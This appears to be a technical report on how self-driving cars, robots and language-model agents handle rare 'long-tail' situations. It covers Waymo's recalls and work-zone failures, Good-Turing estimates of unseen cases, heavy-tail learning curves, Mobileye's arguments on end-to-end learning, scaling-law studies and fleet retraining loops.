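# Rare situations in self-driving cars, robots and language-model agents: covered or routed around?

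## What counts as a rare situation, and what it means to cover one

Self-driving cars, robots and software agents built on language models handle everyday situations well, and much of their remaining trouble comes from rare ones. Each kind of rare situation seldom occurs, but there are so many kinds that together they are common enough to matter. Engineers call them the long tail, after the long, low end of a graph of how often each kind occurs. The two broad approaches have been to build a system that can handle a rare situation and to arrange things so that the system doesn't have to handle it alone.

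Koopman compares two street scenes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. In the first, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and drive on. In the second, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to SLOW. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, which are all common in any decent training set, but the right action depends on how the three are related.

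Shape, height and a pole that touches the ground are not enough to distinguish an ordinary stop sign from a paddle held by a road worker. Caltrans' *Flagger Control* (2026), the chapter of California's traffic manual on workers who direct traffic, gives the paddle an octagonal STOP face with the same sign code as the ordinary sign. It also recommends a staff tall enough to rest on the ground, with the bottom of the sign at least six feet up. Bright clothing is a clue, and so are traffic cones, though Koopman points out that the work zone may be around a corner.

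Developers have known about the case since at least 2014. In April of that year, Google's *The latest chapter for the self-driving car* said the company's software could detect a stop sign held by a school crossing guard. AP's *Google: Driverless cars are mastering city streets*, from the same month, reported that deciding when to start again was "still a challenge", partly because Google had programmed the cars to drive defensively. Twelve years later, some cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, were starting again too soon. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. According to CarScoops, an Arizona man also found that he could halt Waymo's cars by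 wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it.

### Rare, missing from the data, or dangerous

Writers often use "edge case", "corner case", "long-tail event" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably for rare situations. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the last three as other names for a safety-critical scenario, one in which the car causes or nearly causes a collision or needs an extreme manoeuvre to avoid one. This usage conflates three separate properties of a situation: how rarely it occurs, whether a given system's training data contains it, and how much harm follows if the system gets it wrong.

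The long tail is named for how rarely its situations occur in the world. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) contrasted a world with 100 kinds of unsafe surprise and a world with 100,000 kinds, each a thousand times rarer, so that in both worlds a car meets some surprise about once in a million miles. The second world has the long tail, and it is far harder to learn from. But rarity alone is a poor guide to difficulty or danger. Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026) observe in *SAIL* that a scenario can be rare and trivial to predict, or common and extremely hazardous. Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of somebody walking down the street with a disco ball. Almost no training set contains that, but the omission matters little as long as the software still registers a pedestrian.

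At least one recent dataset, *nuReasoning* (2026), assesses rarity and safety separately when selecting driving clips. A vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text) makes both assessments and then scores each clip from 1 to 10. A clip showing a strange object that does not change what the car does gets a low score, 3 or 4 at most. The top scores go to extremely rare events with an imminent risk of collision or a highly unusual hazard.

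The second property, absence from the training data, explains how a common situation can be an edge case. Koopman proposes to use the term for anything that the training data under-represents or omits, however often it happens in the real world. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothes, a common sight, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a set of a thousand nine-second driving scenarios and classes those at night as long-tail because 88% of the recordings come from daytime, even though night itself is common.

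Whether something is an edge case depends on the system, and it can change when the system does. Rao and colleagues make a related complaint about research that uses a model's prediction errors to pick out hard cases. They object that a case that is hard for one model can be trivial for another.

Koopman goes further and holds that any mistake a self-driving car makes, equipment defects aside, is by definition an edge case, because it shows that the car lacked training on something. That would include mistakes around school buses. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since May 2025, and that the school district in Austin had asked the company to stay off the roads in the mornings and afternoons of school days. School buses are common enough that, as Tech Brew notes, many people would not call this an edge case.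 Koopman's definition also leaves no room for a system that saw plenty of examples and learned the wrong thing from them, and Koopman himself reports that extra training sometimes fails to fix a fault. It is more useful to keep only the narrower part of his proposal, that an edge case is a situation that a particular system's training data under-represents, and to investigate whether that caused a particular mistake.

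"Out-of-distribution" is the most technical of these terms, but Sinha, Sharma and colleagues concede in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) that it has no generally agreed precise definition. It usually means "unlike the training data". Engineers who train a drone's vision on daytime pictures and then fly it at night have changed the distribution, meaning the mix of inputs and how often each occurs. Koopman distinguishes two ways a new input can fall outside the training data. A damp road after rain lies between the dry roads and the wet roads in the training data, and the software may arbitrarily treat it as either. A flooded road is far from both, so the software has no basis for deciding how to treat it.

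A long-tail event need not be out-of-distribution in the strict sense. Sinha and colleagues point out that even when the world matches the training distribution exactly, a model may do badly on inputs too rare to appear much in a finite sample. Koopman compares this to a lottery, where a record of a million tickets will almost certainly include no grand prize, even though the grand prize is part of the lottery. A team with no data from rain can collect some by driving in the rain, but if an event was always possible and never came up, more driving of the same kind will find it slowly.

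The third property is severity, which determines whether the other two matter. *WZPlanner* (2026) cites federal figures of 891 deaths in US work zones in 2022, 742 of them drivers and passengers. These figures give only a rough idea of the danger of disobeying a worker's sign, because they cover all traffic, not just drivers who disobeyed one. Workers with paddles often control a stretch where one lane serves both directions, so a car that sets off too early may meet oncoming traffic head-on.

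The road worker's sign therefore rates differently on each of these measures. *Dash2Sim* (2026) lists such workers among the rare behaviours on the road, and notes that work zones tend to combine them with rare objects and rare lane layouts. But the larger companies probably have many examples of the sign in their data by now, and a car that mishandles it can kill someone.

### Covered, routed around, or simply mishandled

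In this report, a rare situation is covered when the system handles it acceptably by itself, whether or not the training data contained it. It is routed around when the developer or operator excludes it beforehand, or when the system responds by stopping or passing it to a person. A third possibility is that the system continues and gets it wrong.

People disagree about what standard "acceptably" implies. Russell Ong of iMerit, a firm that labels edge-case data, told Tech Brew that traditional carmakers have learned that the bar is closer to 99.997% than to 99.9%. He didn't give a unit, and one failure in about 33,000 miles is quite a different level of safety from one in about 33,000 trips.

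Three of the six ways of dealing with the road worker try to cover the case. The most direct is to collect more recordings of hand-held signs and train on them. Tesla did this for stop signs, and *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes the many forms its engineers had to handle, including signs waved by construction workers and signs attached to school buses. Where recordings are scarce, simulation can supply more examples. *WZPlanner* trains on synthetic work zones with varied objects, weather and visibility, while *Dash2Sim* turns ordinary dashcam videos into simulated scenes that respond to a driving system's actions.

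The remaining way to cover the case is general reasoning. A system that understands people and roads well enough might work out that someone in a bright vest beside a row of cones, holding a pole that isn't fixed in the ground, is directing traffic, even if it had never encountered such a person. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) argues that this kind of reasoning, rather than more data, is the answer to the long tail. Olson makes the same argument using the example of a sixteen-year-old fresh from driving lessons, who has seen very little but can still think through a new situation.

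The other three ways route around the worker. One is to keep cars off the roads where the problem is worst. In 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides while it worked on construction zones, according to news reports in the AI Incident Database. In November of that year California banned its robotaxis from the state's freeways, and the company then suspended freeway service nationwide, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Avoiding freeways reduces encounters but doesn't end them, since road crews also dig up ordinary streets.

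The car can also stop because it has no good plan. In the road worker example, this failure is hard to spot because stopping is also the correct first move. A car that is responding correctly to the sign and a car that is stuck look the same until the worker shows SLOW and waves the traffic on. Futurism describes a video of a Waymo that jerked to a stop in front of a construction worker with a stop sign and did not make its left turn. The cause is unclear, but the worker was giving hand signals while pointing the stop sign at the car, so the software may have received conflicting instructions. A stopped car can also be a nuisance or a danger. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists abrupt stops and obstruction at work zones among the known failures of automated vehicles.

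Finally, the car can send its camera views to a person elsewhere, who advises it while it keeps control of its own movement. This is called remote assistance. The person sees the worker turn the sign and confirms that the car may go. This works only if the car's software can detect when its reading of a scene is uncertain. If it mistakes the paddle for an ordinary stop sign, the car will stop, wait a moment and pull away without requesting help.

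Real services combine these methods. A car may handle nine hand-held signs by itself, then stop at the tenth and call for advice. The recording of the tenth may then be used in the next round of training. Coverage is therefore the share of situations a system handles by itself, and it can rise as the system learns to handle cases it once needed help with.

### Cars, robots and language-model agents

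The official scale of driving automation does not measure that share. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the familiar levels, runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5. A Level 4 system performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain, the stated places, roads, weather and hours its maker designed it for. When it cannot go on normally, it also performs its own fallback, such as pulling over, so no user needs to stand ready to take the wheel. A Level 5 system does the same wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive. Waymo's cars are Level 4, and Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* attributes the difference from Level 5 to scope, since the car already does all the driving inside its domain.

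Routing around rare situations is thus part of what Level 4 means. According to the standard, driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have met the definition for decades. They could do so because barriers keep out nearly everything unexpected. Human help does not lower the level either. In one of the standard's examples, a Level 4 vehicle comes upon unannounced roadworks, reports that it cannot proceed, and receives a new path from a person elsewhere. Even a Level 5 car may pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm or a flood, as a sensible human would.

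Robots and language-model agents have the same problem, though they have no equally familiar scale. A robot policy is the rule, now often a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Sinha and colleagues imagine household robot arms that fold clothes and wash dishes under such a policy. In their example, which resembles the stop sign case, a vision system that has learned to recognise cooking items partly by the kitchen behind them may fail on a pan left on a sofa.

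A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model receives a goal, issues a command such as a web search or a change to a file, receives the result, and chooses the next command until it judges the task finished. An agent's rare situations can also consist of ordinary parts. For example, identical files and requests to delete duplicates are both common, but one of the files may be a copy that the law requires the company to keep.

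Self-driving cars have by far the longest public record of these systems, mostly because they operate on public roads. Other road users film them and complain about them, schools count their violations, and regulators collect crash reports and publish recalls. Google announced nearly 700,000 self-driven miles as early as 2014, and *Bad drivers should have their cars driven by robots (now with link)* (John Q, 2018) cites state data showing 22 accidents involving General Motors' test cars in California in a single year. The record has faults, and *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety thinks the federal monitoring system needs improvement. But a robot in a warehouse or an agent inside a company's computers leaves much less for outsiders to examine, and its operator largely decides what they hear about.

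That makes driving the best place to study two questions. The first is whether the share of situations that need exclusion, stopping or human help falls towards zero as systems improve and experience accumulates, or levels off above zero. The second is whether the answer for cars also applies to general agents, which aren't confined to a road network and often have no equivalent of pulling over.

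## How much stays unseen as experience grows

A system that learns from experience will need less and less help only if new kinds of situation become rarer. The quantity to track is the missing mass, the probability that the next situation is of a kind never seen before. Engineers can estimate it from the situations already recorded.

### Counting the kinds seen once

The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. Alan Turing devised the method while working on the Enigma cipher, and his assistant I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a fleet of cars has logged 200 unusual situations, and 18 of them were the only one of their kind. The estimate is 18/200, or 9%, so about one in eleven of the next unusual situations should be of a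 new kind.

This works because any entry in the log can stand in for the next observation. If we remove one at random, the other 199 lack its kind only when it is one of the 18, which happens 9% of the time. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, note that the expected estimate from n observations exactly equals the expected missing mass after n−1.

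The estimate doesn't show what the unseen kinds are or how much harm they could do. It also depends on how finely a team divides situations into kinds. A team that logs mattresses, ladders and canoes separately will have many more kinds seen once than a team that logs them all as "object in road". A useful rule is to put two situations in the same kind if a system that has learned to handle one also handles the other, in which case the missing mass depends on the system as well as on the world.

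Good-Turing also assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and a fleet that drives the same streets every day doesn't quite meet that condition. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator can keep its error small relative to the missing mass for every distribution. Good-Turing fails, for example, when each kind is half as common as the one before. It does work when the probabilities fall off slowly, as a power law, which is the case that worries engineers most. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014) derive tight confidence intervals for that case in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*.

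### How slowly the unseen share falls

That case is a heavy-tailed distribution. If the kinds are ranked from most to least common, the rare ones keep a large share of the total probability however far down the ranking one goes. The usual model is Zipf's law, in which the kind at rank i has probability proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than 1. The closer β is to 1, the heavier the tail.

A kind with probability p escapes n independent observations with probability (1−p)^n, which is roughly e^(−np). The expected missing mass is the sum of p(1−p)^n over all kinds, as Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, set out. Kinds much commoner than 1/n will almost all have appeared by then, and kinds much rarer than 1/n mostly won't have. The borderline is the rank at which i^(−β) is about 1/n, so i is about n^(1/β). The missing mass is roughly the total probability beyond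 that rank, which is proportional to i^(1−β). Substituting n^(1/β) for i gives

missing mass ≈ constant × n^(−(β−1)/β).

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derives the same law in full for a learner that memorises what it has seen and fails on everything else. For β = 2, the formula gives a failure rate of a little under 1% after 10,000 observations and a little under 0.1% after a million, so a tenfold improvement takes 100 times as much data. For β = 1.25, the same improvement takes 100,000 times as much data.

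The missing mass shrinks much faster when the tail is lighter. Hutter shows that if there are only m kinds, all equally likely, it shrinks exponentially once the number of observations, n, passes m. If the probabilities fall exponentially with rank, ten times as much data cuts the missing mass about tenfold.

None of these works measures β for driving, so their numbers can't be used to forecast the progress of self-driving cars. They do show how much β affects the mileage a developer needs. A developer can plan around a tenfold drop in failures for each hundredfold increase in mileage, but needs another method if the same drop takes 100,000 times the mileage.

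### Mobileye's case for a harder limit

Hutter's learner masters a kind after one sighting. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that a neural network may need far more. They work for Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and they argue against end-to-end learning, which trains one model to go from sensor input to action without hand-designed stages in between.

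Driving often allows several correct actions, but a recording shows only the one the driver took. In their model, 90% of examples are of a common type with two equally correct answers, and the training data gives one of the two at random. The other 10% are rare examples with Zipf probabilities, and each has a single correct answer. A network with one hidden layer learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the network's weights slightly after each example.

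Over T steps, a rare example with probability p turns up about p·T times. Each appearance pushes the relevant weight the same way, so the signal grows as p·T. The common examples push the weights as well. Because their answers are random, these pushes cancel on average, but their sum still wanders, like a person taking random steps left and right, and the typical distance grows as √T. In a space of d dimensions only about 1/√d of each push falls along the direction that matters for one rare example. The noise is therefore about √(T/d), and the ratio of signal to noise is p·√(T·d). For the network to learn the example reliably the ratio must be at least about 1, which requires

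T ≥ about 1/(d·p²).

If an example has a probability of one in a million and the network has d = 1,000, the example appears once in a million steps on average, but by this bound the network needs a billion steps to learn it. The error, which is the total probability of all the kinds still unlearned, falls as T^(−(β−1)/(2β)), half the exponent of the missing mass. The factor by which the data must grow for any given improvement is therefore squared.

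| β | Data needed to cut the missing mass tenfold (Hutter) | Data needed to cut error tenfold (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| 1.25 | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

This extra wait comes from the training method, though the post calls it an information-theoretic limit, meaning that the data doesn't contain enough to learn from. In the post's construction, each rare example always has the same answer, so a lookup table would learn it from one sighting and improve at the rate in the table's middle column. The extra wait applies only to kinds rarer than about 1/d, because for more common kinds, the wait to see one at all is longer than the wait the bound imposes.

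The appendix also doesn't establish how long its noise estimate holds during training. In the ideal solution it describes, the hidden neurons responsible for rare examples stay switched off whenever a common example comes in. A neuron of this type passes no correction back to its incoming weights while it is off, so common examples would stop disturbing those weights. The noise estimate must therefore describe an earlier stage of training, before the neurons have specialised.

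Plain SGD is also a poor stand-in for how developers train large models. Most language models learn with Adam or a relative of it, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on a small GPT-2 model. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on all words. In a second experiment, the researchers added about 10,000 new classes, with five examples each, to a standard set of handwritten digits, so that half the data belonged to rare classes. Ordinary gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned it. Giving rare classes more weight in training also helped SGD. These results concern how well a model fits its training data, and the slow learning occurs even without random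 noise, so they don't refute Mobileye's mechanism. They do show that the choice of training method can matter a great deal for rare cases.

The penalty disappears in a simpler setting without sampling noise. In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) analysed a model that predicts each word from the one before. For β above 1, the number of gradient steps needed grows with the same exponent as in the missing-mass calculation, with no squaring. Their results are also a reason not to treat Adam as a general cure, since a simplified version of it did much better than gradient descent at β = 1 but scaled worse on lighter tails.

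Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells an alternative to pure end-to-end learning, and the post ends by directing readers to it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua claim only that collecting more data brings diminishing returns, not that end-to-end learning cannot work. They also conjecture, without proof, that deeper networks would fare worse than their simple one. Their argument is a plausible account of one way that a large amount of ordinary driving data can hinder learning from rare situations, but it doesn't show that this must happen in real cars.

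### Loss is not a failure rate

The post cites the "Chinchilla law" for language models as evidence that real systems learn this slowly. It reports that, under this law, error falls as T^(−α) with α below 0.1. At α = 0.1, cutting error from 1% to 0.01% would take 10^20 times the data.

The small exponents come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which found 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computing power. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the Chinchilla model, used a different formula, with one term that shrinks as the model grows, another that shrinks as the data grows, and a constant. *Predict before you train* (2026) gives the exponents of that fit as 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to another body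 of text and obtained about 0.35 for both.

The constant accounts for much of the difference. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 comes from the unpredictability of text and cannot be removed. Halving the removable part, from 0.3 to 0.15, lowers the total by only 7.5%. A formula without a constant, like that of Kaplan and colleagues, makes this look like slow progress, although they note that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. With an exponent of 0.28, a hundredfold cut in the data term takes about 14 million times the data, which is still an enormous amount but less than a trillionth of 10^20.

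Neither exponent describes how often a system fails, however. The loss measures how little probability a model gives, on average, to the word that actually comes next, and even a perfect model of English would often give that word a low probability. Likewise, if half of all drivers pass a parked van on the left and half wait behind it, a perfect predictor of their choices has a permanent loss of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), even though either choice is correct. In Mobileye's own model, the common examples alone contribute a permanent loss of about 0.62, although neither answer to them is ever wrong.

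A low average loss can also hide serious failures. An event that occurs once in a million examples barely changes the average, even if the model's mistake would kill someone. Modest changes in loss can also accompany large changes in performance. Chinchilla's loss on one collection of Wikipedia text was about 4% lower than that of Gopher, a larger model trained with the same computing budget, but its error rate on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects was 32.4%, compared with Gopher's 40%. The Wikipedia comparison may overstate Chinchilla's advantage, because Chinchilla trained on four times as much data and so had more chances to see the test text.

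The post's remark that β = 2 is "a moderate tail like natural language" needs correcting too. *Emergence of linguistic laws in human voice* describes two forms of Zipf's law: the number of words that occur exactly n times falls roughly as n^(−2), while the frequency of the word at rank r falls roughly as r^(−1). Mobileye's formula uses ranks, so the matching value for language is about 1, where the tail is heavier and the formula no longer works. Neither value fits all words, since *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws are Determined by the Expansion* reports an exponent above 2 among very rare words.

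### Fixing failures one at a time

Koopman reached a pessimistic conclusion about road testing without using any theory of neural networks. The slides *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compare a world with 100 kinds of unsafe surprise to one with 100,000, then consider a billion miles of testing. Both worlds produce a surprise about every million miles, so the test yields about 1,000 surprises. If there are 100 kinds, each has come up about ten times, and with luck the engineers have fixed them all. If there are 100,000, the test has revealed about 1% of them, and fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

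Koopman calls this the heavy-tail ceiling. The two worlds have the same failure rate at the start, but their Good-Turing estimates would differ by the end of the test. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would have appeared only once, so the estimated missing mass would be close to zero. The estimate would be about 99% with 100,000 kinds, because nearly every surprise would be the only one of its kind.

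The second world isn't heavy-tailed in Zipf's sense, because it has a finite number of kinds of surprise, all equally rare. After several hundred billion miles, almost no surprises would remain. The ceiling comes from the practical limit on how far anyone can drive. In his summary, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that a heavy tail *could* prevent developers from reaching acceptable safety by driving and fixing failures as they occur. He recommends generalising from observed cases to whole classes of unusual ones.

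Another argument against repairing failures one at a time, familiar in discussions of AI safety, is that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features in a situation, and fixing one combination does not fix the others. Suppose a car has 100 subsystems and any six of them can interact to cause a failure. There are about 1.2 billion such sets of six. If 30% of all failures are of this sort, engineers could spend millions of hours repairing them individually and hardly reduce that 30%.

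The argument's weak point is that having many possible ways to fail doesn't necessarily make failure likely. Early self-driving cars often failed for simpler reasons, such as mistaking a woman walking with a bicycle for a cyclist, and one repair to the vision system might prevent thousands of different incidents. Supporters of the argument reply that a car that still makes such mistakes hasn't yet reached its long tail.

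The largest technology companies have built extremely complex and valuable software by releasing it with bugs and fixing the ones that came up. Their products are still full of bugs, but few of those bugs could kill anyone. Whether this method is good enough depends on how low the failure rate has to be before the product is worth using. Fixing failures as they appear can reach a threshold well above zero, even if it could never find every failure. In a later essay, Koopman similarly asks whether developers can catch enough edge cases for people to live with the residual risk, which is the rate of harm that remains after all safeguards have acted. Koopman thinks that point is "easily a decade away", if developers can reach it at all.

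### Rareness or the shape of the tail

Liu and Feng argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that learning is hard because dangerous events are rare and driving involves a vast number of variables, so most data contains almost no information about those events. They consider it "not essential" whether the distribution has a long tail.

Liu and Feng's central result concerns the gradient, the direction in which training should move the weights. If ordinary driving contributes nothing to the gradient on average, and all the useful information comes from dangerous events, then averaging over all the data gives a much noisier estimate than counting only the dangerous events, though both are right on average. If the events make up one in a million examples, the variance is at least a million times as large. The proof also assumes that the size of an example's gradient doesn't depend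 on whether the example is dangerous. They say that neither assumption has to hold exactly, and that the one about size is most plausible early in training.

They add that the problem gets worse as cars get safer, because a safer car meets fewer dangerous events and so has less to learn from. They also report that existing methods for rebalancing data can usually handle up to about 1,000 common examples for each rare one, while in driving there are often more than a million.

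The disagreement with Mobileye is smaller than it looks. The bound T ≥ 1/(d·p²) depends only on how rare an example is, and the shape of the tail matters only later, when Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add up everything still unlearned. Liu and Feng are right that a single event can be hard to learn even if the world contains no other rare events, but the number of kinds of event still determines how much a repair achieves. If one kind, seen once in a million miles, caused all the danger, a team could remove the danger by finding and fixing it, whereas fixing a thousand kinds would barely reduce the danger in Koopman's world of 100,000.

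Liu and Feng propose three remedies: training on more rare events, improving the ability to generalise and reason, and making dangerous events less frequent. For the second, they point to human beginners, who typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours.

### Two ways out

The pessimistic calculations above all assume that each kind of situation must be learned separately. If situations share parts, there can be much less to learn. For example, 100 sorts of object, 100 sorts of place and 100 ways of behaving combine into a million situations, but a system that can work out how parts combine has only the 300 parts to learn. Shared learning is so valuable because there are too many combinations to repair one at a time. Knowing the parts is not enough without knowing how they combine, as the road worker's stop sign showed.

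Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, tested the idea on artificial data. They generated inputs from layers of rules, much as a grammar generates sentences, so that the same rule appeared in many different inputs. How often each rule appeared followed Zipf's law, which made some rules far rarer than others. When a network had to classify whole inputs, its error eventually fell with the same exponent as for Hutter's memorising learner, because one unfamiliar rule could make the network misread the whole input. When the task was to predict the next symbol, the long-run rate of improvement depended on the layered structure, and the rarity of the rules affected only the details. Sharing parts can therefore greatly reduce the number of situations that must be learned separately, but if the parts themselves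 have a heavy tail, progress may still slow down in the same way. Data from driving are needed to determine which result describes it better.

The other option is a response that is safe whatever the situation turns out to be. A car that brakes for any solid object in its path doesn't need to know whether the object is a sofa or a canoe. According to Koopman, people get through novel situations partly by sensing that something is wrong and reducing their exposure while they work out what to do. In this report's terms, a car has covered the situation if it slows and steers safely around the unknown object, and has routed around the situation if it stops and waits for help.

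If 1% of situations are new and the car recognises and safely handles nine in ten of those, the share of situations that are new and not handled safely drops to 0.1%. Achieving the same reduction with more data alone would take 100 times as much data at β = 2 and 100,000 times as much at β = 1.25. But the car must either notice that a situation is unfamiliar or respond in a way that works even when it doesn't notice, and Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in edge cases. A generic response such as braking must also be safe where the car uses it, and on a fast road it may not be.

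### New kinds keep arriving

These calculations all assume a fixed list of kinds, but new kinds keep appearing. The title of *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws are Determined by the Expansion* refers to the "adjacent possible", the set of things that are one step from what already exists. Each new thing makes others possible. For instance, once delivery robots share the pavement, cars may meet a robot stuck on a kerb, and then a passer-by stepping into the road to free it.

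This sets a minimum on the missing mass for any system that has to learn each new kind separately. Suppose that each month new kinds appear that make up 0.1% of the situations a car meets, and that developers take three months to find each one, retrain the system and send out the update. Then about 0.3% of situations will be unfamiliar at any time, however many years the company's cars have been driving. A larger fleet lowers this minimum by meeting new kinds sooner, and so does faster retraining, but old recordings from before there were delivery robots, for example, do very little to lower it.

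## Learning from fleet data and repairing failures one by one

The faster a company can turn one car's failure into a repair for every car, the sooner a new kind of situation becomes familiar. Most developers use much the same loop. They detect a failure or near miss, search the driving logs for similar cases, label or correct them, and retrain the model. Then they test the new version for regressions (things that used to work and no longer do) and release it to the fleet. The update can spread a fix or a new fault to thousands of cars.

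### Where the loop can break

Failures are easiest to detect when they leave an obvious trace, such as a collision, hard braking or a safety driver taking the wheel. But if a car confidently does the wrong thing, such as driving past a stopped school bus, and hits nobody, its log may look like that of an ordinary trip. The school district in Austin, Texas, found such violations by reviewing video from its own buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

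Searching the logs requires a description of what to look for. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of 6.39 million miles of Waymo's driving that combined hand-written rules with a vision-language model. The criteria included uniformed people directing traffic, cyclists losing control, and animals or debris on the road. The search flagged 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that material. Their review shows how often the search flagged something ordinary, but not how many rare events the search missed because nobody had thought to describe them.

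Labelling is difficult because a recording shows what the driver did, which may not have been the best choice or the only good one. Xu and colleagues asked trained raters to score three possible paths for each scene out of 10. Raters deducted two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for needless braking or inefficiency. A path with one safety violation can therefore still score 8, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a path is safe.

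Retraining may then change too little, because the few corrected cases are far outnumbered by examples of ordinary driving, as in Mobileye's signal-to-noise argument. Giving the new cases more weight can make the car too cautious, so that it stops for every parked bus. Regression tests should catch this, but engineers write most of them for failures they already know about. Release also takes time, because a careful company updates its cars in stages, and the cars not yet updated keep running the old version.

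### What more driving buys

The loop repairs particular failures, but a developer can also train a larger model on more driving and hope that many failures disappear together. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues tested this at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). They trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, using 5.6 million miles (about 447,000 hours) of driving by human safety drivers. Each model received five seconds of history, including the road layout, traffic lights and the movements of other road users, and predicted the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once.

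The prediction loss fell as a power law as the computing budget C increased. For the best use of a given budget, the number of parameters should grow as C^0.63 and the number of training examples as C^0.44, so ten times the computing calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as much data. These exponents don't describe how quickly driving failures disappear.

Baniodeh and colleagues measured failures separately, by having the models drive in 30-second simulations. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as the computing budget grew. This is good evidence that lower prediction loss can lead to better driving, a link that earlier comparisons of different models had often failed to find. But the best-fitting curve includes a constant, so it flattens out above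 zero. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is due to the limited dataset, overlapping examples and the simplified description of each scene. They also warn that their range of budgets is too narrow to establish a law for failures.

The study also provides little evidence about the rarest events, since one that happens once in a million miles would appear only five or six times in the whole collection. The failure count includes both collisions and cases where the car merely drove more slowly than a person, so a model could improve its score greatly by copying the pace of ordinary human driving more closely.

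A fleet can get more training examples from the other vehicles it records. When Baniodeh and colleagues left out the recording car's own path and trained only on the road users around it, ten observed miles were as useful as two or three miles of demonstrated driving. A fleet's recordings are therefore more useful than its own mileage suggests. However, they also include drivers who break the law, for example by illegally passing school buses.

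The dataset from the 6.39-million-mile search tests the rare cases more directly. Waymo released 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, with 2,037 for training and the rest for validation and testing. Xu and colleagues put the frequency of such situations at under 0.03%. That is the share of miles for all the categories combined, roughly one mile in 3,100. Some of the situations are surely much rarer, but a busy robotaxi fleet will encounter at least one of them every day.

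Fine-tuning a version of Google's Gemini model on the training clips raised its average score on a similar set of scenes from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more camera views and letting the model sample several answers raised it to 7.39. Poutine, the best of the outside entries that Xu and colleagues discuss in detail, scored 7.99 on the public test, and its developers had used the score itself as the reward in training. The scale is narrower than it looks, because even a path that turns the wrong way gets 4 points. The raters' minimum for a safe and feasible path is 6, and we can't tell from an average near 8 how many clips fall below that. No one drives the proposed path either, so a small error can't grow into a larger one.

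### Training on named failures

Mobileye proposes to focus training on whole classes of failure, much as Koopman recommended generalising from single cases to classes. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) calls the method scenario boosting. It targets failures that happen every time a situation arises, but in situations too rare to affect the average loss much. The paper's example is a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road and facing the traffic.

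Boosting, an older technique, repeatedly gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong. In its extreme form it minimises the worst loss on any single example, but then one mislabelled picture can dominate training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take the worst case over scenarios instead, and the average within each scenario:

min over models θ, max over scenarios s, of the average loss of θ on examples drawn from G(s)

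Here, s is a situation that can be named in words, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and G(s) is a source of varied examples of it. Averaging over the examples in a scenario mostly removes the effect of a single bad label but still reveals failures that recur across many of them.

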